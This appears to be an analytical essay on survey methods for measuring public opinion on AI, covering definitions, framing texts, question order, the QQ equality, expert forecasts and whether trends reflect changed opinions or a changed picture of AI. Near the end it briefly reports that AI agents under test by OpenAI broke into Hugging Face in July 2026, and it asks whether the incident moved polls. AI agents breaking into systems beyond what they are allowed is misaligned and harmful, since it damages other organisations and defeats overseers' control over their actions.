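The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, wanted a definition of AI that would help the public think about bias and regulation. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions, and rated the statements again. All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data, and one added that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". The pilot preceded surveys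 that the institute dates to between July 2022 and March 2023, so it probably took place before ChatGPT existed.

After reading a definition, 21% of people said their understanding of AI had changed. Average answers to the nine statements became more accurate by the institute's standards, and the institute concludes that seeing a definition is enough to improve understanding. The pilot doesn't support that conclusion, because it had no control group. People may answer differently the second time because they have had a few minutes to think or have guessed what the researchers want.

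The later surveys, with 7,867 people in all, did include control groups, which read nothing. FrameWorks Institute reports that a definition alone didn't seem to be enough for people to understand that AI can be biased, although people in the early testing had become more likely to reject the idea that AI is always unbiased. Longer explanations worked better. The published differences from the control group range from about 2% to 7%, and some of the smaller ones fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The institute chose these results to support its recommendations, so they are likely to be among the stronger ones.

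A definition may affect what people talk about more than it affects their opinions. In focus groups and interviews, some people argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading in a definition that AI isn't conscious, they seemed reassured, and the conversation turned to how humans design and use it. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wants people to think about present harms to poor and minority communities. A campaigner who worries about losing control of advanced AI would call the same definition misleading, since a machine doesn't need to be conscious to be hard to control.

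One of the FrameWorks surveys came close to testing what matters most for polls such as Pew's, which is whether people's views change when chatbots are added to a list of everyday examples of AI. One group read a text that gave spam filters, fraud alerts and film recommendations as examples. The text then discussed bias. Another group read nearly the same text with an added paragraph on ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. The methods supplement gives no figures comparing the two groups.

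### Texts that give people a reason

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either nothing to read or one of several short texts. The positive texts said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by far more if combined with other policies. The negative texts named ChatGPT and said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Each text cited either a scientist or a news article.

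Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. People who read nothing averaged 8.5. Reading positive texts raised the average by 20.5 points, and reading negative texts lowered it by 29.4. Shifts in these directions were expected, since people had just read an answer to the question.

| Question (scale from −100 to 100) | Effect of positive texts | Effect of negative texts |
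|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| AI's effect on your own life | +3.3 (not significant) | −5.7 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Expected future use of chatbots | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

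The effects were generally smaller on questions further from the topic of the text. The effect of the negative texts on people's views about their own lives depended on which variables the researchers controlled for. Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference to any answer.

The negative texts affected broader views of AI, while the positive ones mostly didn't. Bad news may have a stronger effect than good news. But Brodeur and colleagues point out that the texts also used different examples. The positive ones were about managing buildings, and the negative ones were about ChatGPT and AI in general. If people see ChatGPT as a typical example of AI and a thermostat as a marginal one, the inclusion/exclusion model would predict the same pattern. Separating these explanations would require two more texts, one about AI that makes buildings waste energy and one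 about chatbots that save it. People do seem to connect the two technologies somewhat, since willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription was 8 points higher on the same scale among those who had read about energy-saving buildings.

Which harm a text names also affects how people respond. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction or similar catastrophes had the least in every demographic group. Campaigners for AI regulation will presumably choose their examples accordingly, and a pollster who wanted a particular result could do the same.

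### A ranking

These experiments used different scales, so the table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average as a percentage of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a gap of 1 point is 25%. This measure tends to give larger results for experiments with many versions or small groups, where extreme averages are more likely, so the ranking matters more than the exact percentages. For social media, the calculation counts the two most confident answers as one.

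| Rank | What the researchers changed | Experiment | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The use of the system | Langer and colleagues, ability at thirteen tasks | 46% |
| | | Langer and colleagues, fairness in two workplaces | At least 25% |
| 2 | Information about the exact topic of the question | Brodeur and colleagues, AI and the environment | 25% |
| 3 | The name of the system, for an unpopular use | Langer and colleagues, fairness and trust in evaluating calls | 18% and 20%, partly chance |
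| 4 | Information about a neighbouring topic | Brodeur and colleagues, AI's effect on humanity | 6% |
| 5 | One sentence for or against AI | Bingaman and colleagues | 5% |
| 6 | Two well-known examples | Aizpurua and colleagues, social media | About 4% |
| 7 | The name of the system, in comparisons with humans | Langer and colleagues, ability at thirteen tasks | 5%, not significant |
| 8 | Pictures alone | Bingaman and colleagues | No significant effect |
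| 9 | Humanlike language | Hou and colleagues | Evidence of no effect on 12 of 13 measures |

Listed examples rank low, but that ranking is based on an experiment that named two of the most famous social media platforms. The food experiments suggest that obscure examples would change answers more. A definition of AI that mentioned autonomous weapons or software for choosing jurors might therefore have a much larger effect than one that mentioned ChatGPT, especially among people who know few other kinds of AI.

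## Does question order change answers about AI?

Moving a question to a different place in a survey can change what people have in mind when they answer it, even if its wording stays the same. Very few researchers have tested this with questions about AI, and most of the evidence on question order comes from older polls about politics. The clearest test on AI, a 2026 study of opinions on regulation, found that some preferences shifted by 3 or 4 percentage points depending on when in the survey people answered, while the strongest preference hardly changed.

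### How one question affects the next

An earlier question can bring cases to mind, set a standard of comparison or make people want to seem consistent. If a survey asks about AI weapons before it asks about regulating chatbots, thoughts of harm and a wish to seem consistent would probably raise support for regulation. But chatbots might also seem less dangerous compared with weapons, which could lower it.

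The direction of an order effect is therefore hard to predict. In one experiment by Tourangeau and Rasinski, people supported welfare spending less after answering questions about the government's duty to provide services such as hospitals and roads, but only when those questions came in a block just before the one on welfare. Tourangeau and Rasinski think people are more likely to set a thought aside when they can tell where it came from. So five questions in a row about AI weapons might affect a later answer less than the same five scattered through the survey, or push it the other way.

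The effect of asking specific questions before a general one is just as unpredictable. Tourangeau and Rasinski cite a study in which people judged driving standards in general less harshly after judging young drivers, apparently because they left young drivers out of the general judgment. Some people similarly left out their marriages when rating their lives. In *Question order bias revisited*, a preregistered experiment, an agency's grant recipients reported higher overall satisfaction when questions about specific services came first. This contradicted an earlier study.

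Textbook examples probably exaggerate how much question order usually matters, because striking cases get into textbooks. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) analysed a Facebook survey that varied the question order. About 10% of the possible question pairs showed any effect of one question on the next, and the effects were small.

### Clinton and Gore

The main example in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) is a Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans from September 1997. Gallup asked separately whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. It asked half of the sample about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first.

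| Version | Clinton is honest | Gore is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 50% | 60% |
| Gore first | 57% | 68% |

Gore led by 18 points (68% to 50%) in answers to the first question, but by only 3 points (60% to 57%) in answers to the second. Both men did better when the question about Gore came first.

Gore looked worse after Clinton, and Clinton looked better after Gore, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people had used the first man as a standard for the second. People may have been thinking of the administration as a whole, with Clinton bringing its faults to mind and Gore its virtues. Or they may have wanted to be consistent, since it is a little odd to call the vice-president honest and then call the president dishonest. The percentages don't show which explanation is right.

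The same question about two leading Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, produced a contrast effect instead. Among people who answered yes or no in March 1995, 48% called Gingrich honest when asked about him first, and 41% did when asked about him after Dole. Dole's rating rose slightly, from 69% to 71%, when he came after Gingrich. A pollster asking about two chatbots would have trouble predicting whether the answers would follow the Clinton pattern or the Gingrich one.

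### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer found something in the Clinton and Gore poll that the order of the questions did not change. They call it the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". For two yes/no questions, A and B, the share of people who answer them differently should be the same in either order:

$$p(A_yB_n) + p(A_nB_y) = p(B_yA_n) + p(B_nA_y).$$

Here $p(A_yB_n)$ is the share of people asked A first who say yes to A and then no to B. The other terms work the same way. The next table covers only the 879 people who answered yes or no to both questions, so its figures differ slightly from Gallup's.

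| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton is honest | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore is honest | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither is honest | 28.9% | 21.3% |

When the Clinton question came first, 22.1% of respondents answered the two questions differently ($4.5 + 17.7$, allowing for rounding). When the Gore question came first, 22.5% did ($19.9 + 2.6$). Asking about Gore first made "both" more common and "neither" less common by 7 or 8 points each, but it barely changed the share who answered differently about the two men.

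The prediction comes from the mathematics of quantum physics, where measuring one property can change the result of measuring another. Wang and Busemeyer represent a person's belief as an arrow, or vector, $s$. Saying yes to question A replaces the arrow with its projection, roughly its shadow, in the direction that stands for yes, and the person then answers question B from this changed belief. If $A$ and $B$ are the projections for yes, and $I$ leaves an arrow as it is, then $I - A$ and $I - B$ are the projections for no. The chance of two matching answers is $s^{\top}Ms$, where

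$$M = ABA + (I-A)(I-B)(I-A) = I - A - B + AB + BA.$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so question order can't affect the share of matching or different answers. It can still affect each question's own percentage. Inside Science reports that Wang doesn't claim the brain is a quantum computer.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) found strong support for the equality in national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each (*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*). *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016), which is otherwise critical of such models, reports that there were 70 of these surveys.

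If the equality fails, that would suggest that reversing the questions changed something besides which answer came first. It failed in Gallup's 1999 poll on whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. When the question about Rose came first, 34% answered the two questions differently, compared with 19% when the question about Jackson came first. Each question followed a sentence about the accusations against that player, so reversing the questions also reversed the background information. Many AI surveys describe each use of AI before asking about it, so the equality could fail in them for the same reason.

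Passing the test doesn't show that people think in the way the quantum model describes. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a much simpler mechanism passes too. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability $r$, perhaps to seem consistent, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares who would say yes to each question when it comes first, the share answering differently is

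$$(1-r)\left[p_A(1-p_B) + (1-p_A)p_B\right],$$

which is the same in either order. This mechanism doesn't describe people well either. It predicts larger order effects when $p_A$ and $p_B$ are further apart, and Kang notes that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship (a correlation of .04).

*Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) points out that the simplest version of the quantum model doesn't fit the Clinton and Gore data. That version predicts that people will be equally likely to switch answers after a yes and after a no. But about 8% of those who had called Clinton honest then said that Gore wasn't, while 38% of those who had called Clinton dishonest said that Gore was honest. More complicated versions of the model avoid this problem.

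Kang also applied the equality to a small language model, but most of the model's answers were so close to certain that the test revealed little about how it produced them.

In AI surveys, the equality is mainly useful as a check. If it holds for a question about AI in hospitals and one about AI in policing, a pollster can report the share of people who answer the two differently without worrying much about which question came first. The share who approve of each use could still depend on the order.

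### A test with questions about AI regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the most direct evidence on order in a survey about AI. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features:

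- its aim was either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation
- either governments or technology firms would write the rules
- the rules would be either national or international

The questions came in three blocks, on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each block opened with a short text about benefits and risks, followed by three pairs of proposals. For each pair, people chose the proposal they preferred and rated both. The computer randomised the features of the proposals and the order of the blocks.

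In this kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a 12-point difference. They favored government rules over rules from technology firms by only about 3 points, and international rules over national ones by a similar margin.

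To test for order effects, Lundgren and Tallberg estimated how much each advantage changed when a block came second or third instead of first. A coefficient of 0.040 means the advantage was 4 percentage points larger than in the first block.

| Feature | Change in second block | Change in third block |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | −0.004 (not significant) | +0.015 (not significant) |
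| Government instead of technology firms | +0.040 | +0.029 |
| International instead of national | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.028 |

The four-point change is larger than the government option's average advantage, which was only about 3 points. If each block came first, second and third equally often, the later blocks raised that average by $(0 + 4.0 + 2.9)/3 = 2.3$ points. The advantage in the first block would then have been only about 0.7 points. Researchers who stopped after one block might have concluded that people didn't care whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules. The three significant changes are unlikely to be due to chance, since all had p-values of .002 or less.

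The reason the later answers differed is less clear. If each topic only pulled the next one towards itself, the shifts would cancel out across the random orders and the average advantage wouldn't grow. People favoured government rules for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace, so thinking about AI weapons first might have made someone want more government control at work, and thinking about office software first might have made them want less of it in policing.

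Something must therefore have pushed answers towards government more often than away from it. Perhaps warfare and policing stay in people's minds longer than the workplace does. Perhaps people formed a clearer preference with practice, or after reading more about AI's risks. Fatigue seems less likely, because tired people usually choose more haphazardly, which would shrink the advantage. It would help to compare workplace answers given after the warfare block with those given after the policing block, but the published test combines all three topics.

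The steady preference for safety fits the view that people have real opinions and that careful polling can measure them. The estimate for the third block is consistent with an increase of about 3 points, but even that would be small next to the 12-point advantage. Another possible explanation is that people had harms in mind from the start, because every block, including the first, opened with a text naming specific risks. The later blocks would then have had little to add.

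Order also mattered within each pair of proposals. People chose the one listed first 55.8% of the time, so being first helped a proposal nearly as much as being about safety. Randomising the features kept this effect from favouring any one of them, but an ordinary poll that always lists the same option first can favour that option.

### Asking about risks before benefits

No published study appears to have run a more basic experiment, in which half of a sample rates AI's risks and then its benefits, the other half does the reverse, and everyone then says how they feel about AI overall. Some polls repeat a question after reading people one-sided statements, but this tests the effect of the statements, not the order of the questions. The scandal experiment varied the order of its ratings, but it was small and was not about AI.

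Some of the data needed to test whether question order changes answers about AI may already exist. In its June 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) asked how important it was for people to be able to tell whether AI had made a picture, video or text, and how confident they were that they could. Pew randomised and recorded the order of the two questions. Anyone with the data could check whether people who had just said they weren't confident cared more about being able to tell. However, both questions appeared on the same screen, so people could have read the second before answering the first.

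### Forecasts by AI experts

Experts know more about AI than most survey respondents, but their answers can also depend heavily on how a question is asked. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecasts are now dated, but the survey is still useful because the team asked similar questions in different ways.

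Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the researchers got fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability that this would be possible by then. The other half got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each would be reached. The combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years (around 2057) in the first group and after 17 years (around 2040) in the second. Grace and colleagues didn't know which format was more accurate, so they gave them equal weight and reported 2047.

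How the survey described the milestone affected the forecasts even more. When it asked about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. That was 69 years later than the forecast for machines doing every task, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also found gaps of more than 60 years.

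Question order may explain part of this gap. Before forecasting full automation, researchers estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected would be among the last automated. Thinking of the hardest job to automate probably pushes the forecast later. This may correct an oversight rather than add a bias, since full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated. But the effect of order is hard to isolate, because everyone who forecast full automation answered these earlier questions first. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the set about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

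The effect of fixing years or probabilities doesn't appear in every survey. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used both formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would be able to feel or perceive anything (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They found no significant difference between the formats (p = .882). Still, researchers given the year 2100 gave a median probability of 70%, while those given a probability of 90% gave 2100 as their median year. The format with fixed probabilities had no option for "never", which may have made some forecasts too early.

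No newer comparison of the two formats for human-level AI seems to exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an April and May 2026 survey, part of a regular panel, that asked again when rapid AI progress might come. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes a much larger wording effect in the institute's 2023 survey on existential risk. Rewording one question there reportedly changed the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000, the difference between 5% and one in 15 million.

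## Do trends show changed opinions or a changed picture of AI?

Even when the wording of a question stays the same, a trend can mislead if people come to understand a word differently, as they may have with "AI". In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% of Americans told Pew that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By August 2023, 52% did. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the whole trend.

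| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Pew Research Center worded the question differently in 2021, but *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023) notes no change of wording between December 2022 and August 2023. In both surveys, people read a definition that mentioned recognising speech and pictures before they answered. Concern rose 14 points over those eight months, while the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%, so growing awareness probably explains only part of the rise in concern.

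People may have come to think worse of the same technology, or they may have started to picture something else when asked about "AI". Someone who thought of voice assistants in 2022 and of ChatGPT in 2023 could give a more worried answer the second time without having changed her mind about either.

### Two ways for a topline to move

Suppose each person thinks mainly of one kind of AI when answering. Let $s_k$ be the share of people who think of kind $k$, and $c_k$ the share of those people who are concerned. The topline is $C = \sum_k s_k c_k$, and its change between two surveys splits exactly into two parts:

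$$\Delta C = \sum_k \bar{c}_k\,\Delta s_k + \sum_k \bar{s}_k\,\Delta c_k,$$

where a bar means the average of the two dates. The sum with $\Delta s_k$ is the effect of a changed picture of AI, and the sum with $\Delta c_k$ is the effect of changed opinions about each kind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people think of voice assistants when asked about AI and 30% think of programs that write text. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second are concerned, the overall share is $0.7 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 60 = 39\%$. If the groups then swap sizes while concern within each stays the same, the overall share rises to 51%. It would also reach 51% if concern rose by 12 points in both groups and nobody changed what they pictured. The two changes can also cancel out, so a flat trend doesn't prove that neither occurred.

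A changed picture of AI may be reasonable. If much of the AI that people now come across writes text, they are right to think of that kind. But it would be wrong to read the trend as a growing dislike of, say, face recognition.

### Thinking of a different member of the group

The idea comes from research on attitudes to social groups. In experiments published in 1997, the psychologists Tiffiny Sia, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and their colleagues found that people's attitudes to a group changed when they thought of a different member of it.

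This explanation assumes that people think of particular members when they judge a group. *Activation of exemplars in the process of assessing social category attitudes* (Sia et al., 1999) tested this assumption without asking people what was on their minds, using anagrams with more than one solution, word fragments and reaction times. On all three measures, exemplars were more active in people's minds after they had judged their attitude to a category than after they had judged a definition of it. If the same is true of attitudes to AI, people who agree on what the word means may still think of different cases when they say how they feel about it.

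Lord and Lepper built a theory on such findings. Lord's *Houses Built on Sand* describes people as responding to something by combining their assumptions about it with what they perceive in the situation, which explains both why attitudes change and when they match behaviour. It follows that attitudes should predict behaviour better when people have similar things in mind while stating an attitude and while acting. Sia (1996) calls this the "matching representations" hypothesis in *Activation of exemplars and characteristics*. For example, a woman may well seem inconsistent if she thinks of a chatbot when a pollster asks about AI and of a data centre when she votes on a local plan to build one.

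What people have in mind can vary even over a few weeks. Garcia-Marques, Santos and Mackie (2006), in *Stereotypes*, ran four studies with 267 participants in all. Three of the studies measured the same people's stereotypes more than once, partly by asking which members of a group came to mind, and overall found only low to moderate stability. Random variation of this kind mostly cancels out in a national average, but the changes don't cancel out when a product launch gives millions of people the same new example.

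People's attitude to a category should depend most on its typical examples. Loken, Joiner and Peck (2002), in *Category Attitude Measures*, asked students to rate charities and chocolate bars, as categories and individually. For each student, they multiplied the rating of each example by how typical the student thought it was, and summed the results. This index correlated moderately with the student's attitude to the whole category, and the five most typical examples predicted that attitude about as well as all eleven. The study doesn't show which attitude came first, since someone who likes chocolate bars in general may rate each one generously. If chatbots have replaced robots as the typical example of AI, attitudes to AI should now follow attitudes to chatbots more closely.

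It is unclear when that replacement happened, or whether it did. In August 2023, YouGov asked Americans to choose from a list what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Robotic automation was the most common choice at 20%, ahead of text-generation tools at 13% and customer support chatbots at 10%. People aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults were more likely to think of text generation first. Americans therefore still had no standard picture of AI nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers could estimate the two parts of the formula by repeating this question alongside Pew's.

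### What people had in mind when they answered

On October 30, 2025, Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had been thinking of programs such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

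People's answers depended heavily on whether they had considered AI's effects on society. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of the sample who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance or profits going to a few large companies, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The groups had roughly 320 and 180 people, so the 31-point gap in agreement has a margin of error of about 9 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

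If $w$ is the share of people who consider society, overall agreement is

$$62(1-w) + 31w = 62 - 31w.$$

With $w = 0.36$, this gives $0.64 \times 62 + 0.36 \times 31 = 51\%$, which matches the published 50% apart from rounding. If 60% of people considered society and agreement within each group stayed the same, overall agreement would fall to 43%. Second Raven predicts a shift in this direction as people encounter AI in hiring, credit, policing and elections.

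Second Raven also predicts a sharp reversal in net opinion, but its own figures don't support this. Disagreement would be $10 + 29w$ percent, where $w$ is the share of people who considered society. If that share were 60%, 27% would disagree and 43% would agree. Disagreement would equal agreement only if about 87% of people considered society.

Any way of dividing a sample, whether by age or shoe size, reproduces its total, so the match with the topline is not evidence for the theory. The figure of 43% also depends on the assumption that people who start thinking about society will answer like those who already do, which there are good reasons to doubt.

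Respondents explained their answers after giving them, and people are good at finding reasons for what they have just said. Someone who disagreed out of a vague dislike may have mentioned jobs because that sounds like a proper reason. Or sceptics may pay attention to AI's effects on society because they are already sceptical. If only half of the 31-point gap came from what people considered, agreement would fall to about 47% instead of 43%. Second Raven also sells this kind of interview, which it recommends in the same article as a remedy for misleading polls. An experiment could settle this by asking a random half of a sample to think about their own lives before answering, and the other half to think about the country.

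The study doesn't explain the Ipsos result either. Ipsos found that 41% of people disagreed, but no mixture of Second Raven's two groups could produce more than 39%. In Second Raven's survey, 30% of people neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 17% in the Ipsos survey, so Second Raven's survey may have made it easier to avoid taking a side.

### From search engine to friend

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, tracked the public's picture of AI more directly. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month online from May 2023 to August 2024, with four months missing, and collected 11,790 usable answers to a question asking for the best metaphor for how AI works. One person compared AI to a dog that may suddenly bite, and another to an uncle who is right half the time.

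The researchers grouped most of the answers into 20 common metaphors, of which the most common were a tool and a brain (10% each) and a search engine (9%). They scored human-likeness with a language model that estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". They scored warmth and competence by how close each answer was in meaning to lists of words associated with each quality.

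Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. People compared AI less often to a computer or a search engine and more often to a friend, a teacher or an assistant.

The percentages make some of these changes sound larger than they were. Average warmth was around 0.1 or lower on a scale from −1 to 1, so a rise of 41% is only a few hundredths of a point. In the whole study, 286 people compared AI to a friend, about 24 a month. Still, several metaphors moved in the same direction, and use of "computer" fell steadily (a correlation of −.92 with time).

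Pew's concern figure barely changed between August 2023 and August 2024, while the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected became friendlier to AI. Perhaps the metaphors people choose have little to do with how worried they are. Or a warmer picture of AI may have reduced worry while news about jobs or deepfakes increased it, and the overall figure would not show either change. The metaphor study can't help explain the jump in concern before August 2023 because it began only in May of that year.

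The metaphors people use for AI predict how much they trust it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. But Cheng and colleagues surveyed different people each month, so they can't tell whether anyone's trust changed when their metaphor did. They also asked for the metaphor before the questions about trust, and acknowledge that this order may have influenced the answers.

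### The same definition before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* compares Swiss survey answers from 1,514 people in early 2022 with answers from 1,488 people in mid-2023. To keep people's picture of AI the same, the researchers gave both groups the same definition of AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions. The examples were digital assistants such as Alexa and Siri, self-driving cars, personalised recommendations, robots, content moderation and facial recognition. The definition limited AI to systems "in use today and their obvious further developments" and excluded machines like Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

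People then said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as setting an insurance premium, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner. The average share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%. Part of the increase may have come from people who would previously have chosen a milder answer, since the share answering "rather unacceptable" fell by about a point. The share who wanted only humans to make such decisions rose from 18% to 26%.

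Rejection rose by 6 points in Switzerland, even though the survey named the decision and fixed the examples. If growing concern came only from a changed picture of AI, those steps should have prevented most of the rise. The results suggest that some people really did become less willing to let AI make important decisions. The Swiss rise was less than half of the rise in American concern. The fixed definition might explain the difference, but so might differences in country, dates and questions between the surveys.

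The researchers write that, despite the definition, the shift may partly reflect "evolving conceptions" of what counts as AI. The definition didn't mention programs that write text, but by the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. The phrase about obvious further developments may also have changed meaning. In early 2022, the obvious next step from Siri was a slightly better version, but eighteen months later it was a program that could hold a conversation about a patient's symptoms.

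Acceptance among people with university degrees stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Less-educated people may have had fewer examples of AI in mind beforehand, so that ChatGPT and the news about it changed their picture of AI more, as the set-size principle would predict. But they may also have had more reason to worry about the technology, and the survey had no question about what respondents were picturing.

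### A question that names ChatGPT

Pollsters can also keep respondents' picture of AI consistent between surveys by including an example in the question. The American pollster Scott Rasmussen has asked registered voters three times whether "artificial intelligence programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America. The results appear in Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026).

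| Survey | Good | Bad | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 35% | 34% | +1 |
| July 2025 | 48% | 28% | +20 |
| March 2026 | 39% | 39% | 0 |

Answers to a question that names ChatGPT changed much more than Pew's trend, although they should have changed less if Pew's trend moved mainly because people pictured different things. Between August 2023 and June 2026, the difference between Pew's excited and concerned shares stayed between −40 and −43. The result on the ChatGPT question rose 19 points and then fell 20. For samples of 1,000, the margin of error on such a change is about 8 points, so both the rise and the fall are too large to be sampling error.

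The questions differ in more than the example. Pew asks about feelings and offers a popular middle answer, which people whose views are shifting may choose. Whether something is good for America is a broader judgment that may depend on politics. In the March 2026 survey, that question came after one about AI programs used by the US government, which could have brought surveillance or weapons to mind. The published trend doesn't show which questions came before it in 2023 and 2025.

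Even naming ChatGPT doesn't fully ensure that people surveyed in different years picture the same thing, because the product has changed under the same name. In June 2023, voters were judging a new program that wrote poems well but often got facts wrong. By March 2026, "programs like ChatGPT" could include software that searches the web, writes code and carries out tasks for its user. To compare opinions of the same thing, a pollster would have to describe what the program does, and a description from 2023 would have seemed outdated by 2026.

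On a more specific Pew question, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71% between August 2024 and June 2026, while overall concern about AI rose by only one point. Most people who expected job losses in 2024 may already have been concerned, leaving the overall figure little room to rise.

### The same people asked twice

Surveying the same people again can rule out one explanation for a trend, a change in who answers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 Americans, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. The second survey included 93% of the people interviewed in the first.

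Expectations of AI's overall impact on the country hardly changed, with 42% expecting it to be negative in the first survey and 39% in the second. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Among people interviewed both times, it rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). The term "data centre" has a fairly definite meaning, so the rise looks like a real change of opinion. When people answer a question about AI's impact, they evidently don't think much about data centres or don't give them much weight.

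People's answers about AI's overall impact had a correlation of .64 between the two surveys, so although the total stayed steady, many people must have become more hopeful while others became less so.

Annenberg also asked about 13 areas that AI might affect. In the first survey, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. In the second, 6% expected a positive effect on personal privacy and data security, and 69% a negative one. Because views differ so much by area, a few months of news about hospitals or stolen data could change answers about AI in general, even if nobody changed their mind about medicine or privacy.

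### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A case this vivid might have changed the public's picture of AI, but the Annenberg interviews ended on July 19, too early to capture much of the reaction.

The most useful comparison is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that at the end of September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes this as "little changed" from its poll in March. There is no sign of a large shift in this judgment, although other news during those six months could have offset an effect of the break-in.

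The question about daily life may be a poor way to detect a change in opinion, because an attack by one company's software on another company's computers doesn't obviously affect anyone's daily life. Opinions about autonomous agents are more likely to have changed. When Quinnipiac asked about those in September, 33% were more concerned about agents harming humanity and 52% about humans using AI to do so. But the poll release gives no earlier figure for this question, so the 33% could be a rise, a fall or no change.

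The headline results of other polls from the autumn have the same limitation. In September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)), and most people in another poll called AI bad for society (ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026)). These results don't show whether rogue agents had alarmed the public, because half of Americans were already more concerned than excited in 2023, and we can't tell from a headline figure in October what the same question would have found in June.

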